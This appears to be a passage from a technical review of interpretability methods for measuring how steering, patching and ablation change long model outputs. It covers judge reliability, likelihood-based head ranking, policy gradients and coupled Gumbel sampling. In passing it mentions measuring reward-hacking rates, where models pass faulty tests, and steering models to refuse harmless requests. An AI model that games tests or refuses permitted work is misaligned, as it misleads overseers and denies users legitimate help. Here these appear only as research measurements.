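McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that read the whole response and rated from 0 to 10 how far it recovered from the distraction, whether or not it explicitly restarted. A person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. For the responses that the judge had scored 8 or more, the judge's average was 8.2 and the person's was 3.3. Some of these responses had never left the topic, some were in another language, and in others the distraction had persisted throughout. McKenzie and colleagues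 drew no quantitative conclusions from this judge's scores.

### Errors of judge models

The stricter rubric was much more reliable. On 1,000 responses, McKenzie and colleagues' judge and four others agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether there was more than one attempt. This agreement is meaningful because the sample deliberately included all the responses with several attempts. In a random sample of the large model's responses, where several attempts are rare, a judge that never found a second attempt would still agree with the original judge 92.6% of the time.

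Agreement between judges doesn't rule out shared mistakes. In *PERSONA* (2026), judges from three organisations agreed that personality traits became stronger as steering increased. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three could be reacting to the same exaggerated wording. Comparing a judge with people is a stricter test. Meek and colleagues' judge reached an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels for hacking sentences. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, so if the two were equal, each would be about 78%. These labels went into building the directions. The hacking rate for whole runs should be easier to judge, because passing a faulty test is evidence of a hack.

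The effect of such errors on a rate is simple to calculate. If the judge detects a share t of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate r appears as

r · t + (1 − r) · f.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, a fall from 27% to zero would appear as a fall from 25.8% to 2%, which is accurate enough. But a true rate of 0.1% would appear as 2.1%, and nearly all the reported cases would be false positives.

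The calculation also assumes that steering doesn't change t or f, but it may. McKenzie and colleagues' judge found no second attempts in 7,892 unsteered responses, so it rarely raises false alarms on ordinary text. We can't infer from this how often it does so on text that steering has made strange, which is where all the reported cases come from.

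## Cheaper estimates of effects on long responses

McKenzie and colleagues needed nearly 4,900 responses per condition to test one group of features. To find a model's important components, a researcher would have to repeat a test like this for every candidate. In a model with 1,600 attention heads, generating just one response per head to each of 50 prompts would give a judge 80,000 responses to read. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate the effect on a long response without generating a new response for each component.

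### The likelihood of a stored response

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur et al., 2026) replaces the rollouts with two responses the model has already written. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a change in the prompt, such as asking for verse instead of prose, and the possible intermediate steps are the attention heads.

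The procedure works as follows:

1. Write an original prompt and a contrasting one that differ as little as possible, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by "What is truth?"
2. Let the model answer both by greedy decoding, and store the original response r and the contrasting response r′.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the output of one head with its output on the contrasting prompt. This is called activation patching.
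4. Calculate how probable each stored response is under the patched model.
5. Repeat for every head and every pair of prompts, rank the heads by average score, and steer the highest-ranked ones.

Let q be the patched model's distribution of responses to the original prompt. The score of a head is

ln q(r′) − ln q(r).

Suppose the unpatched model gives the verse response a log probability of −150 and the prose response −40, a difference of −110. If patching one head changes these to −146 and −41, the score is −105. The patch has moved the difference by 5 nats, so the verse response is now about 148 times as likely relative to the prose one. (The published formula doesn't subtract the −110, but this makes no difference to the ranking, because the unpatched value is the same for every head.)

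A judge would have missed this effect, because the patched model would still almost certainly answer in prose. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers, gives as a motivation that judgments by people or models are costly and provide only coarse feedback. The log probability reflects small changes and has no sampling noise. Computing it requires no judge and only one pass over the finished text, which was about 128 tokens long.

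Patching 1,600 heads separately for 50 pairs would still take 160,000 passes, two for each head and pair. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore also tried attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from the gradient. By their count, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair for all the heads together, or 150 passes for the 50 pairs. Their formula multiplies the gradient by the original activation minus the contrasting one. A first-order approximation should have the opposite sign, but this is probably a misprint, since the method worked well. In a third variant, they set each head's output to zero.

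### Results on refusal, flattery and verse

The experiments covered three chat models, Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, and three tasks with 50 pairs of prompts each. The first task was to make a model refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as a request for instructions to plant a flower and a request for instructions to plant a bomb. The second was to make a model less flattering to users who loved a haiku, using pairs in which the user asked for a critique after saying "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". The third was the change from prose to verse.

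One of the two baselines chose heads at random. The other trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's activations and chose the heads whose probes best distinguished the two kinds of response. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then steered the chosen heads in three ways: adding the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt, overwriting the activations with the contrasting average, or applying a trained adjustment called ReFT.

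A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses. A response counted as a success only if it got the top rating for showing the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. The table averages the published success rates over the nine combinations of model and task.

| Way of steering | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Heads set to zero | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
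| Adding the difference in averages | 51% | 51% | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Overwriting with the average | 39% | 38% | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| ReFT | 31% | 32% | 21% | 29% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

Attribution patching did as well as activation patching here, with less compute. Both beat random selection with every steering method. Their advantage over probes was 14 percentage points when steering added the difference in averages, but only one to three points with the other methods. When overwriting was used for verse, probes did much better on two of the three models (45% against 20% on Qwen, and 33% against 13% on SOLAR).

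These averages include many poor settings, because each combination covers ten steering strengths and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%. With the difference in averages and fewer than 10% of heads, the best setting achieved 94% to 100% success in eight of the nine combinations and 64% for refusals on SOLAR. But those settings were the best of many on the same 50 prompts used to find the heads. On new data sets, success fell to 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse, and 10–30% for flattery.

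The flattery task was a weak test of the ranking, since steering a random 3% of heads could succeed on every haiku. On some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. The ranking identifies heads that can be used to steer a model, but a researcher who only wants to change the behaviour may not need it.

The savings also apply only to the search for heads. To compare the methods and choose the steering strengths, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated and judged 810,000 responses. A researcher using one method with a handful of settings would need far fewer, but would still need some, because you can't tell from a likelihood score whether steering has made the text incoherent.

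### What a fixed wording leaves out

The split between outcome and wording that applies to sequence KL applies here too. For the stored verse response,

ln q(r′) = ln Q(verse) + ln q( r′ | verse ),

where Q(verse) is the share of all possible responses, weighted by probability, that are in verse. The first term is the rate of the behaviour. The second depends on how likely this particular poem is among all the poems the model might write.

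Suppose patching a head raises the share of verse from 1% to 60% without changing which poems are likely. The stored poem becomes 60 times as likely, which adds 4.1 nats to the score. The share of prose falls from 99% to 40%, which makes the stored prose response less likely and adds another 0.9 nats. In this case the score exactly reflects the change in behaviour.

But if another head also raised the share of verse to 60% and made the model write in rhyming couplets, an unrhymed stored poem could become less likely than before. The score might then fall, even though the head had the effect the researchers wanted. A head that only makes the word "river" more likely would score well on a pair whose stored poem begins with that word. Averaging over 50 pairs should remove most such accidents, but it wouldn't remove the error caused by a systematic preference for rhyme.

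For the same reason, the score does not detect digressions. If the patched model remarks on how hard the question is and then writes the stored poem word for word, this response adds nothing to the stored poem's probability. Suppose the patch raises the chance of such an opening remark from 0.1 to 0.6. The log-probability of a stored response without the remark then falls by ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.81 nats. If neither stored response has the remark, the two losses cancel, so the digression does not affect the head's score.

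Fixed text also hides effects that build up during generation. Once the prefix includes the first line of the stored poem, even the unpatched model will probably assign high probability to more verse. Much of the difference between heads may therefore come from the first few tokens, and the remaining hundred or so may add little. The experiments didn't include the obvious control of ranking the heads by the first token alone. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave for future work whether single tokens and long responses identify the same places to steer. Without that comparison, their results show that the likelihood of a long response is a useful signal, but not that it is more useful than a next-token score.

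### Masking earlier text at a few points

A researcher may also want to know which parts of a chain of thought influenced its later course. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) estimates this from a single rollout without changing its text. It hides a piece of text from only one later position at a time, whereas the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors* hides a sentence from every later token.

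Pivots are positions where the model seems undecided. A position scores higher if its prediction has high entropy, if its two most probable tokens are close in probability, and if the average predictions just before and just after it differ. Chang takes the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart. The method then divides the rollout into chunks of 16 tokens and measures how each chunk affects the prediction at each pivot.

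Let s be the list of log probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary at a pivot, and s′ the same list when the pivot can't attend to the chunk. Let g be a vector of length 1 that points from the predictions at the first pivot towards those at the last. The directional effect is

δ = (s − s′) · g.

δ is positive if access to the chunk moves the prediction in the direction the whole rollout took. A chunk's final score is the sum of its δ values over the eight pivots, after rescaling. Two weights multiply each value, one for how uncertain the model's prediction was at the pivot and one for how much the chunk supported the most probable token there.

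This method takes little compute, with a median time of about 12 seconds per trace on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In a larger test on 500 MATH problems, the median trace had 2,694 tokens, or about 168 chunks. Resampling 100 times from each chunk of such a trace would take about 16,800 rollouts.

The evidence that the scores identify important text is weaker. In four small reasoning models, the top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total absolute score, but they would account for about 15% even if the scores were normally distributed noise. The ranking also changes considerably with the number of pivots. Its rank correlation with the standard ranking was 0.73 with twelve pivots and 0.34 with four.

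As a control, Chang masked random stretches of text instead of the stretches that the method associates with each pivot. Masking the method's stretches had the larger effect on 355 of the 500 problems. The random stretches had the same length but could come from anywhere in the trace, so a difference in distance from the pivot might explain part of the result.

The δ score's use of log probabilities raises another doubt. A token's log probability falls by 2.3 whether its probability drops from 50% to 5% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. The score treats the two changes alike, although only the first could affect what the model writes. Most of the vocabulary is extremely improbable at any given position, so tokens that will never appear could contribute much of the score.

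Chang also tested whether the scores relate to the answer. Partly blurring the input for the highest-scoring chunks lowered the log probability of the correct answer by about 0.34 nats more than blurring random chunks from similar positions (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.19). This result came from the best of several settings, on a subset of traces selected for stability, with the rest of the text held fixed. Chang leaves a comparison with resampling to future work and cautions that such effects don't guarantee a change in the final answer.

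This method does at least score the chunks in a digression, as it does any others. Chunks with negative scores often came from introductory text or from explorations that the model later revised. But a negative score shows only that the chunk pushed some later predictions away from the overall direction. A researcher would still need to let the model write something else to learn whether it would have reached the same answer without the digression.

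### Taking a gradient through sampled text

Policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, can estimate an intervention's effect on the final outcome, including everything that happens in between. One proposal would use them for circuit discovery, the search for the network components and connections responsible for a behaviour.

Fast circuit discovery methods assign each component a variable z, which is 1 when the component works normally and 0 when it has the value it would take on an altered input. They then calculate how the result changes with z. This works for a next-token prediction, which changes smoothly with z. But a small change in z either leaves a sampled token as it was or replaces it with another, so these methods can't calculate a gradient from the final answer back through the chain of thought.

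The average outcome over all possible texts does change smoothly. Let R(y) be the reward for text y, such as 1 for a correct answer, and let p(y) be the text's probability at the current dial settings. The average reward is J = Σ p(y) · R(y). The reward for a given text doesn't depend on z, so only p changes:

∇J = Σ ∇p(y) · R(y).

Since ∇ln p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p(y) with p(y) · ∇ln p(y). The sum then becomes an average over texts that the model writes, and the logarithm splits into one term per token:

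∇J = average over texts from p of R(y) · Σₜ ∇ln p( yₜ | cₜ ).

The score-function gradient requires gradients only of the log probabilities of tokens that the model has already drawn, which are easy to compute. Suppose 30% of rollouts are correct, and slightly strengthening the intervention would raise the log probability of every correct rollout by 0.07 and lower that of every wrong one by 0.03. The success rate would then rise by about 0.3 · 0.07 = 0.021, or two percentage points.

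The probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇ln p is zero, and subtracting a constant from R doesn't change the average estimate. Researchers usually subtract the average reward, which turns R into an estimate of advantage and reduces the noise.

Unlike the other two methods, this one needs rollouts, but it can use the same rollouts for every component. Testing 1,600 heads by ablation would take 1,600 sets of rollouts. The proposed method instead uses one set at each of several dial settings between 0 and 1. It averages the gradients across these settings because a single gradient describes only the effect of a small turn of the dial, and removing a component completely requires a large turn.

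The method handles wording and digressions the way an outcome measure does. If a digression doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, making it more likely adds nothing, on average, to a component's estimated effect. But in a finite sample, a digression of 200 tokens adds 200 random terms to the sum. The terms are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the length. If the tokens are otherwise alike, the estimate for a 10,000-token trace is ten times as noisy as the estimate for a 100-token answer.

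The proposal's author had not implemented it, partly because standard software for fast text generation can't run a network with its dials partway between two inputs. One objection was that small changes in a long chain of thought may have large, unpredictable effects on what follows, so a gradient would approximate a component's real effect badly. The author replied that if the process is chaotic, no method can estimate the average outcome well. If instead only the gradient estimate is erratic, and not the components' effects, resampling many rollouts with and without the component might work better.

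The first part of the reply is too large a concession. Rollouts can differ greatly from each other and still have a stable success rate, which is easy to estimate by counting. In the rounding experiments by Yuan and colleagues, for example, most answers diverged but accuracy on the larger problem set barely changed. The more serious risk, described in the second part, is that the gradient is correct on average but too noisy to use.

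### An implementation on mathematics problems

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since implemented a very similar idea, called integrated policy gradient. They gradually reduce a layer's activations to zero, instead of to their values on another input, and average the gradients along the way. They apply this to the features of a sparse autoencoder or to "neurons", meaning the individual numbers in the channel that connects the layers. As written, their main formula uses rollouts from the intact model at every step, although their derivation requires rollouts from the model with partly reduced activations. Reusing the same rollouts would save compute, but the gradients would no longer be exact.

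When Li and colleagues set the highest-scoring features to zero, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, fell only from 12.1 to 10.8. Setting random features to zero lowered MATH-500 accuracy only to 59.8%. This comparison makes the results strong evidence that the highest-scoring features matter for mathematics in particular.

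Amplifying the selected components had smaller effects. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6% on grade-school problems and from 63.0% to 65.8% on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, but this was only three more problems out of 30, and choosing neurons by the size of their activations did equally well. Li and colleagues report the best configuration they found for each comparison method, which makes small gains easier to obtain by chance.

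Li and colleagues also compared their policy-gradient ranking with a direct test in which they set groups of neurons to zero. Of the top 5% of neurons by policy gradient, 30.5% were also in the top 5% by the direct test, compared with 6.4% for a random selection. For three established attribution methods, which don't trace the outcome back through the whole response, the overlap was only 7% to 9%. Most of the top neurons by policy gradient were still outside the direct test's top 5%, but that test is itself only approximate because it tests neurons in groups.

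The reward can be the number of generated tokens instead of correctness. A 200-token detour then adds 200 to the reward, whether or not the model returns to the same answer. Li and colleagues used this reward to find neurons that control the length of a reasoning model's solutions, and report that they could change the length without losing accuracy.

The overlap with the direct test is well above chance, so butterfly effects don't entirely obscure the gradient. But the mathematics model's solutions to the grade-school problems averaged only about 320 tokens. In a trace 30 times as long, the noise from each rollout would be five to six times as large, and keeping the same precision would take about 30 times as many rollouts.

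## Generating with and without the intervention from the same random draws

When a rollout with the intervention differs from one without it, the cause may be the intervention or the random draws. Suppose a model is about to write "so", "therefore" or "wait", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent rollouts pick the same word only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), even if the intervention has no effect. After a few dozen such choices, the texts have little wording in common. A researcher can average out this randomness by sampling many rollouts, or use coupled generation, which runs the model with and without the intervention on the same random draws, so that an intervention with no effect leaves the text unchanged.

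### The Gumbel-max trick

Reusing the draws requires a sampling method that keeps the randomness separate from the model's predictions. The Gumbel-max trick does this by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. A program can draw a Gumbel number by taking a random u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u).

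Suppose an intervention changes the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The table uses log probabilities as logits.

| Token | Log probability before | Noise | Total before | Log probability after | Total after, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −0.69 | −0.20 | −0.89 | −0.92 | −1.12 |
| therefore | −1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| wait | −1.61 | 0.70 | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.22 |

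Each position in the text gets its own random noise, and the runs with and without the intervention both use it. For example, the original model might write "therefore" where the changed model, with the same noise, writes "wait". The changed model's run produces the text the original model would have written under the intervention, given the same random draws.

If p and q are the token probabilities before and after the intervention, the chance that both runs pick token i is 1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ). Summing over the three tokens gives a 78% chance that the runs pick the same token, compared with 34% for independent draws. No method could exceed 80%, the overlap between the two distributions.

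The trick also has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses to keep the new text close to the old text. The intervention can only replace a token with one that has a higher ratio of new probability to old probability. In the example, the probability of "wait" doubled while the other two fell, so a run that originally wrote "wait" would always keep it.

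### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

If the researcher generated the original text and stored the noise, the second run can simply reuse it. Often only the text exists. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, worked out how to infer noise that could have produced it. At each position, the method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the text so far to get the logits.
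2. Draw a total for the token that actually appears, from the distribution that the highest total follows. This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of Σ e^logit.
3. Draw totals for all the other tokens from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value, so that none of them wins.
4. Subtract the logits. What remains is the noise.

The changed model then generates with noise values that fit the original text, and with fresh noise if it continues past the end of that text. Many sets of values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can produce a different counterfactual text, and each is one sample of what the model might have written.

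The inference works best on text that the model could plausibly have written itself. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, used inferred noise to rewrite students' summaries for a different mark while staying close to the original. Replaying the noise raised similarity from 0.31 to 0.56 with an ordinary Llama model, and from 0.38 to 0.80 after they had trained the model on student writing. (In the second case, however, the rewritten summaries no longer reflected the requested mark.)

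### Moving the Louvre to Rome

Ravfogel and colleagues used counterfactual texts to look for unintended effects of common interventions. They used MEMIT, a method that edits a model's weights to change a single fact, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and koalas' habitat from Australia to New Zealand in another. They also steered models towards truthfulness or from male to female biographies, and compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

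None of these changes should matter much for a random Wikipedia sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues had the original model continue the first five words of 500 such sentences by up to 25 tokens, and used the changed model to generate the counterfactuals. They then measured the normalised edit distance between each continuation and its counterfactual, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, relative to length. The MEMIT edits had the smallest effect, with a distance of 10% to 15%.

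Five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each changed model suggest how the changes are distributed. Each MEMIT edit left four of the five texts unchanged, while steering and instruction tuning changed all 20 of theirs. The one text that the koala edit changed was about the moth *Naarda plenirena*. The original model placed the species in Mexico and Central America, and the edited model placed it in Switzerland and Italy.

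With shared noise, an intervention that does nothing gives an edit distance of zero, apart from rounding errors. A positive distance is therefore good evidence of an effect, but its size is hard to interpret because one changed token can change everything after it. If the chance of a change is 1% at each position, 78% of 25-token texts stay the same, but only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 tokens does. Edit distance also counts every token of a digression, so an inserted check of 200 tokens adds 200 insertions even if the rest of the text is identical.

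Ravfogel and colleagues then took 75 texts in which the original model had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. In one original, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

The new date and founder may be side effects of the edit, or they may follow from the word "Rome", which could make any model more likely to mention a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for both explanations. A further run could separate them by giving the unedited model the text up to and including "Rome" and letting it continue with the same noise. Any remaining difference from the edited model's text would come from the edit itself.

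### Fewer rollouts for the same precision

Sharing draws also helps researchers who only want to compare success rates. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied this for pairs of models, and the same reasoning applies to a model with and without an intervention. Let R be 1 if the original model answers a given question correctly and 0 otherwise, and let R′ be the same for the changed model. For any two random quantities,

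Var(R − R′) = Var(R) + Var(R′) − 2 · Cov(R, R′).

With independent draws, the covariance is zero. Sharing the draws doesn't change how often either model succeeds, so the first two terms and the average difference stay the same. Therefore

Var(independent) = Var(coupled) + 2 · Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance is the one under shared draws. Coupling reduces the noise if draws that lead one model to the right answer tend to do the same for the other. Unlike the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which applies to KL divergence, it works for any score.

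Suppose an intervention raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. In the best case, the changed model succeeds on every draw where the original does, and on another 5% of draws. The variance of the difference is then 0.0475, compared with 0.4975 for independent draws. Measuring the difference with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 pairs of rollouts instead of 4,975.

(Corvelo Benz and colleagues also state the identity for questions chosen at random. It then holds only if the covariance is calculated within each question and averaged, as their later proofs do. Otherwise two models that both succeed on easy questions would appear to benefit from coupling even if no randomness were involved.)

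In experiments on MMLU, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval), they report that coupling saved up to 75% of samples. On MMLU's college computer science questions, comparing Llama models with one and three billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same error, and the largest savings came from more similar pairs. On GSM8K and HumanEval, coupling helped with closely related models, such as an 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version. Less similar pairs had no positive covariance, and coupling saved nothing.

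Removing one small component should leave a model at least as similar to the original as many compressed versions are, which is encouraging. But most of the responses were extremely short, because the models had to answer MMLU questions with a single letter and GSM8K problems with a single number. A single pass gives the exact probabilities for a one-letter answer, so rollouts are unnecessary. The proofs of a benefit also cover only one-token answers. The programs in HumanEval are closer to ordinary text, but only similar models showed gains on them.

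Coupling also does not reduce the variation between questions. If an intervention helps on some questions and harms on others, only testing more questions will reduce that source of error.

Each question should have its own draws, shared only between the two versions of the model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested using one random seed for a whole set of multiple-choice questions, and found that answers shifted together towards the same letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the variance between runs in the share of answers given to each letter was 11.8 times what it would be if answers did not shift together, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws.

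### Scores that depend on the pairing

Coupling doesn't change the average difference in success rates, but it does change some other scores. Suppose a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and otherwise declares a tie. In the example with success rates of 50% and 55%, the changed model wins 27.5% of comparisons and loses 22.5% when the draws are independent. With ideal coupling, it wins 5% and loses none.

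The gap is five points with either independent or shared draws, but the choice can change how three or more models rank by average win rate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses to 500 user questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit version tied for first place with independent draws, but the original was clearly ahead with shared draws, by 36.7% to 35.6%. Anyone reporting a win rate, or the share of texts that an intervention changed, therefore has to state how the texts were paired.

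### Several versions, and texts that need no judge

Two papers from 2026 extend coupling to more than two versions. *Fast A/B/n Testing*, which deals with decision-making systems in general, arranges the versions in a tree and couples each connected pair so that the two make the same choice as often as their probabilities allow. Because a tree has no loops, all these couplings can hold at once without changing any version's choice probabilities. When two versions make the same choice in the same context, one piece of feedback can be used for both.

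*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of sharing to language models. In its "Independent Star" method, the original model p generates a text y. Each changed model q copies the whole text with probability min(1, q(y)/p(y)). Otherwise, it draws a new text from those to which it gives a higher probability than p does. This makes q's complete text identical to p's as often as possible.

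In the earlier example, where an intervention raises the chance of an arithmetic check from 10% to 60%, half the texts would be identical with and without the intervention. In general, the share of texts that has to differ equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts. By Pinsker's inequality, a sequence KL of 0.02 nats means at most 10% of texts have to differ.

Identical texts also leave fewer responses to judge. If the original model and three changed ones all write the same response in a draw, its score cancels from every difference, so no judge has to read it. A judge would need to read it once if the original model's average score were also reported. Some scores cancel from the average difference but still affect its margin of error. For example, if the original model writes A and a changed model writes B in one draw, and they write B and A in the next,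 the average difference is zero whatever the scores, but the variance depends on the difference between the scores of A and B.

In an experiment with lightly retrained models, skipping scores that cancel removed 55.8% of the judgments for one small model and 90.1% for another, even after counting repeated texts only once. Zhang and colleagues also compared a model with later stages of its own reinforcement learning. Coupling and skipping together lowered the cost of generation and judging by 46% to 51%, using eight draws per prompt instead of 16. Both set-ups met the same precision target, but the researchers tested only a few fixed numbers of draws, so the saving at exactly equal precision could differ somewhat. Responses could be up to 768 tokens long, so this comparison is better evidence about longer texts than tests with one-letter answers are.

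### After the first different token

Token-by-token coupling, unlike copying a whole text, raises the question of what shared noise does once two texts have diverged. Both Ravfogel and colleagues and McNichols and colleagues assign the noise by position, so the 301st token of the new text gets the noise of the 301st token of the original. Neither paper measures how often two texts converge again after diverging. Ravfogel and colleagues observe only that small differences in wording quickly accumulate. The argument that follows is an inference from how the method works.

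If the intervention replaces one token with a one-token synonym, later words keep their positions. The model's predictions probably change little, and the shared noise tends to lead both runs to the same words again. But if the model inserts a 200-token check, the sentence that began at token 301 now begins at token 501 and is sampled with unrelated noise. The two runs then continue like independent rollouts, even if the model has returned to the same line of reasoning. A single extra token is enough to do this, as when "and so" replaces "so".

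Such a digression doesn't bias the estimated success rate, but it removes most of the benefit of coupling. In a simple model where diverged texts succeed or fail independently, coupling reduces the number of rollouts needed by the share of pairs that never diverge. With a 0.1% chance of divergence per token, that share is 37% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for 10,000.

Rounding errors add to the problem in long reasoning. In the greedy-decoding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, they alone made more than 90% of one model's answers diverge. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends running the unchanged system twice with the same draws and disregarding any effect smaller than the difference between those two runs.

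Researchers who simulate epidemics have a similar problem. An intervention that prevents one infection can shift the sequence of random numbers, so that unrelated people later receive different draws. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves this by tying each draw to an event instead of its place in the sequence. Text isn't already divided into events like these, but a program could tie each draw to the preceding few words, which would realign two texts after a digression. However, a phrase that recurs would then get the same draw each time, which might trap the model in a loop.

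Another solution is to prevent the texts from diverging. *DiFR* (2025) is a method for checking whether a company runs the model it claims to run. At each position in the company's text, it compares the actual token with the one a reference model would have sampled after the same preceding text, using the same seed. This keeps the noise aligned, but it again measures only next tokens on fixed text.

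### When shared draws show no effect

Mahale also found that an effect of zero on one set of draws doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant. In one artificial example, a first step picks 0 or 1 at random. A later step copies it with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it, and the result is the average of the two numbers. When the later step reverses the number, the result is always ½, whichever number the first step picked. So in about one run in ten, changing the first step has no effect, although the result depends on it directly.

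Fresh draws have the opposite weakness in this example, because they make an irrelevant step look important. Mahale added an irrelevant step before the first one and measured how much the average result after redrawing each step differed from the result of one original run. Redrawing the irrelevant step also redraws everything after it, so it appeared exactly as important as the decisive step. With shared draws, its measured effect was correctly zero. Repeating the shared-draw test with several sets of draws would therefore catch most of the missed effects without making irrelevant steps look important.

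### The answer depends on how the program samples

What a model would have written under an intervention depends on the sampling method as well as the model's probabilities. Another common method lines up the tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each an interval as long as its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. For the three-word example, the table shows how often, among runs in which the original model wrote "therefore", the changed model would have written something else.

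| Way of sampling | "Therefore" changes |
|---|---|
| Scale in the order so, therefore, wait | 67% |
| Scale in the order so, wait, therefore | 33% |
| Gumbel-max | 33%, mostly to "wait" |

All three methods produce the same probabilities as one another, both before and after the intervention, so no experiment on average behaviour could show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel-max partly because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. They also prove that, with more than two options, it is the only method that matches the softmax by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each option. They acknowledge that other methods can also have counterfactual stability and may give different counterfactual texts.

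The choice of method also affects how much coupling helps. Mahale compared methods on artificial distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18. With one random number on a scale, the two runs agreed between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the distribution and the vocabulary size, which went up to 100,000 tokens. With the best possible method, they agree 82% of the time in every case, but that method needs both models' predictions at each draw. Mahale didn't test Gumbel-max, but the formula for its agreement rate implies a minimum of (1 − D)/(1 + D) for a distance D, whatever the vocabulary size. Here that minimum is 69%.

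If a known program generated the text with a known seed, anyone can find out what it would have written under the intervention by running it again with that seed. For a text of unknown origin, Gumbel-max is an assumption about how the tokens were sampled. Pona, Kazemi and Du (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to working token by token because a token's meaning depends on its context. Once the text has changed, noise that favoured the digit "7" in a calculation may be applied in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The paper proposes holding constant higher-level features of what the model does instead of the token-level noise.

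## How many rollouts are needed, and how decoding settings change the result

In long chains of thought, shared random draws stop helping once the two texts no longer line up, so most measurements on reasoning still use independent rollouts. Using more rollouts takes more compute but lets a researcher detect smaller effects. The decoding settings determine which continuations can occur.

### Tokens for one reasoning trace

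The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout that starts partway through has, on average, about half of the trace left to write. With 100 rollouts per sentence, one trace takes

144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens.

A next-token score takes one forward pass over the 4,208 existing tokens, about 7,000 times fewer tokens than resampling needs. The number of tokens needed for resampling also grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more sentences and more text to generate after each one. At the same sentence length, resampling a 20,000-token trace would take about 690 million tokens.

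The number of tokens needed varies just as widely for the other measures. Estimating the sequence KL of the review model for one prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats takes about 420 rollouts of 50 tokens, or 21,000 tokens. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each short answer. If the reward-hacking runs averaged 80,000 tokens, measuring a single rate at one steering setting took nearly five million tokens.

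### Sharing rollouts and stopping early

The figure of 30 million assumes that each set of rollouts is used for two neighbouring sentences, so a trace of 144 sentences needs 145 sets instead of 288.

Sharing rollouts between adjacent sentences also links their errors. Suppose the true success rate is 50% throughout, but 60 of the 100 rollouts after sentence 12 happen to succeed. Sentence 12 then appears to raise the success rate by ten points and sentence 13 to lower it by ten, which looks like a real gain that the model immediately lost. New rollouts from that position alone would settle whether the gain was real. KL scores have no sign, so the same error would make both sentences look too important.

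*Thought Anchors* analyses only the sentences before the answer settles, that is, before the point after which more than 98% of rollouts agree. A researcher could also stop sampling there, but rollouts that start late are short, so this saves little computation. If the answer settles three quarters of the way through, stopping avoids a quarter of the rollouts but only a sixteenth of the tokens.

Stopping during sampling is also riskier than excluding sentences afterwards. If the true agreement is 97%, a set of 100 rollouts passes the 98% threshold about 19% of the time. Stopping at the first set that passes could therefore miss a later digression that might change the answer.

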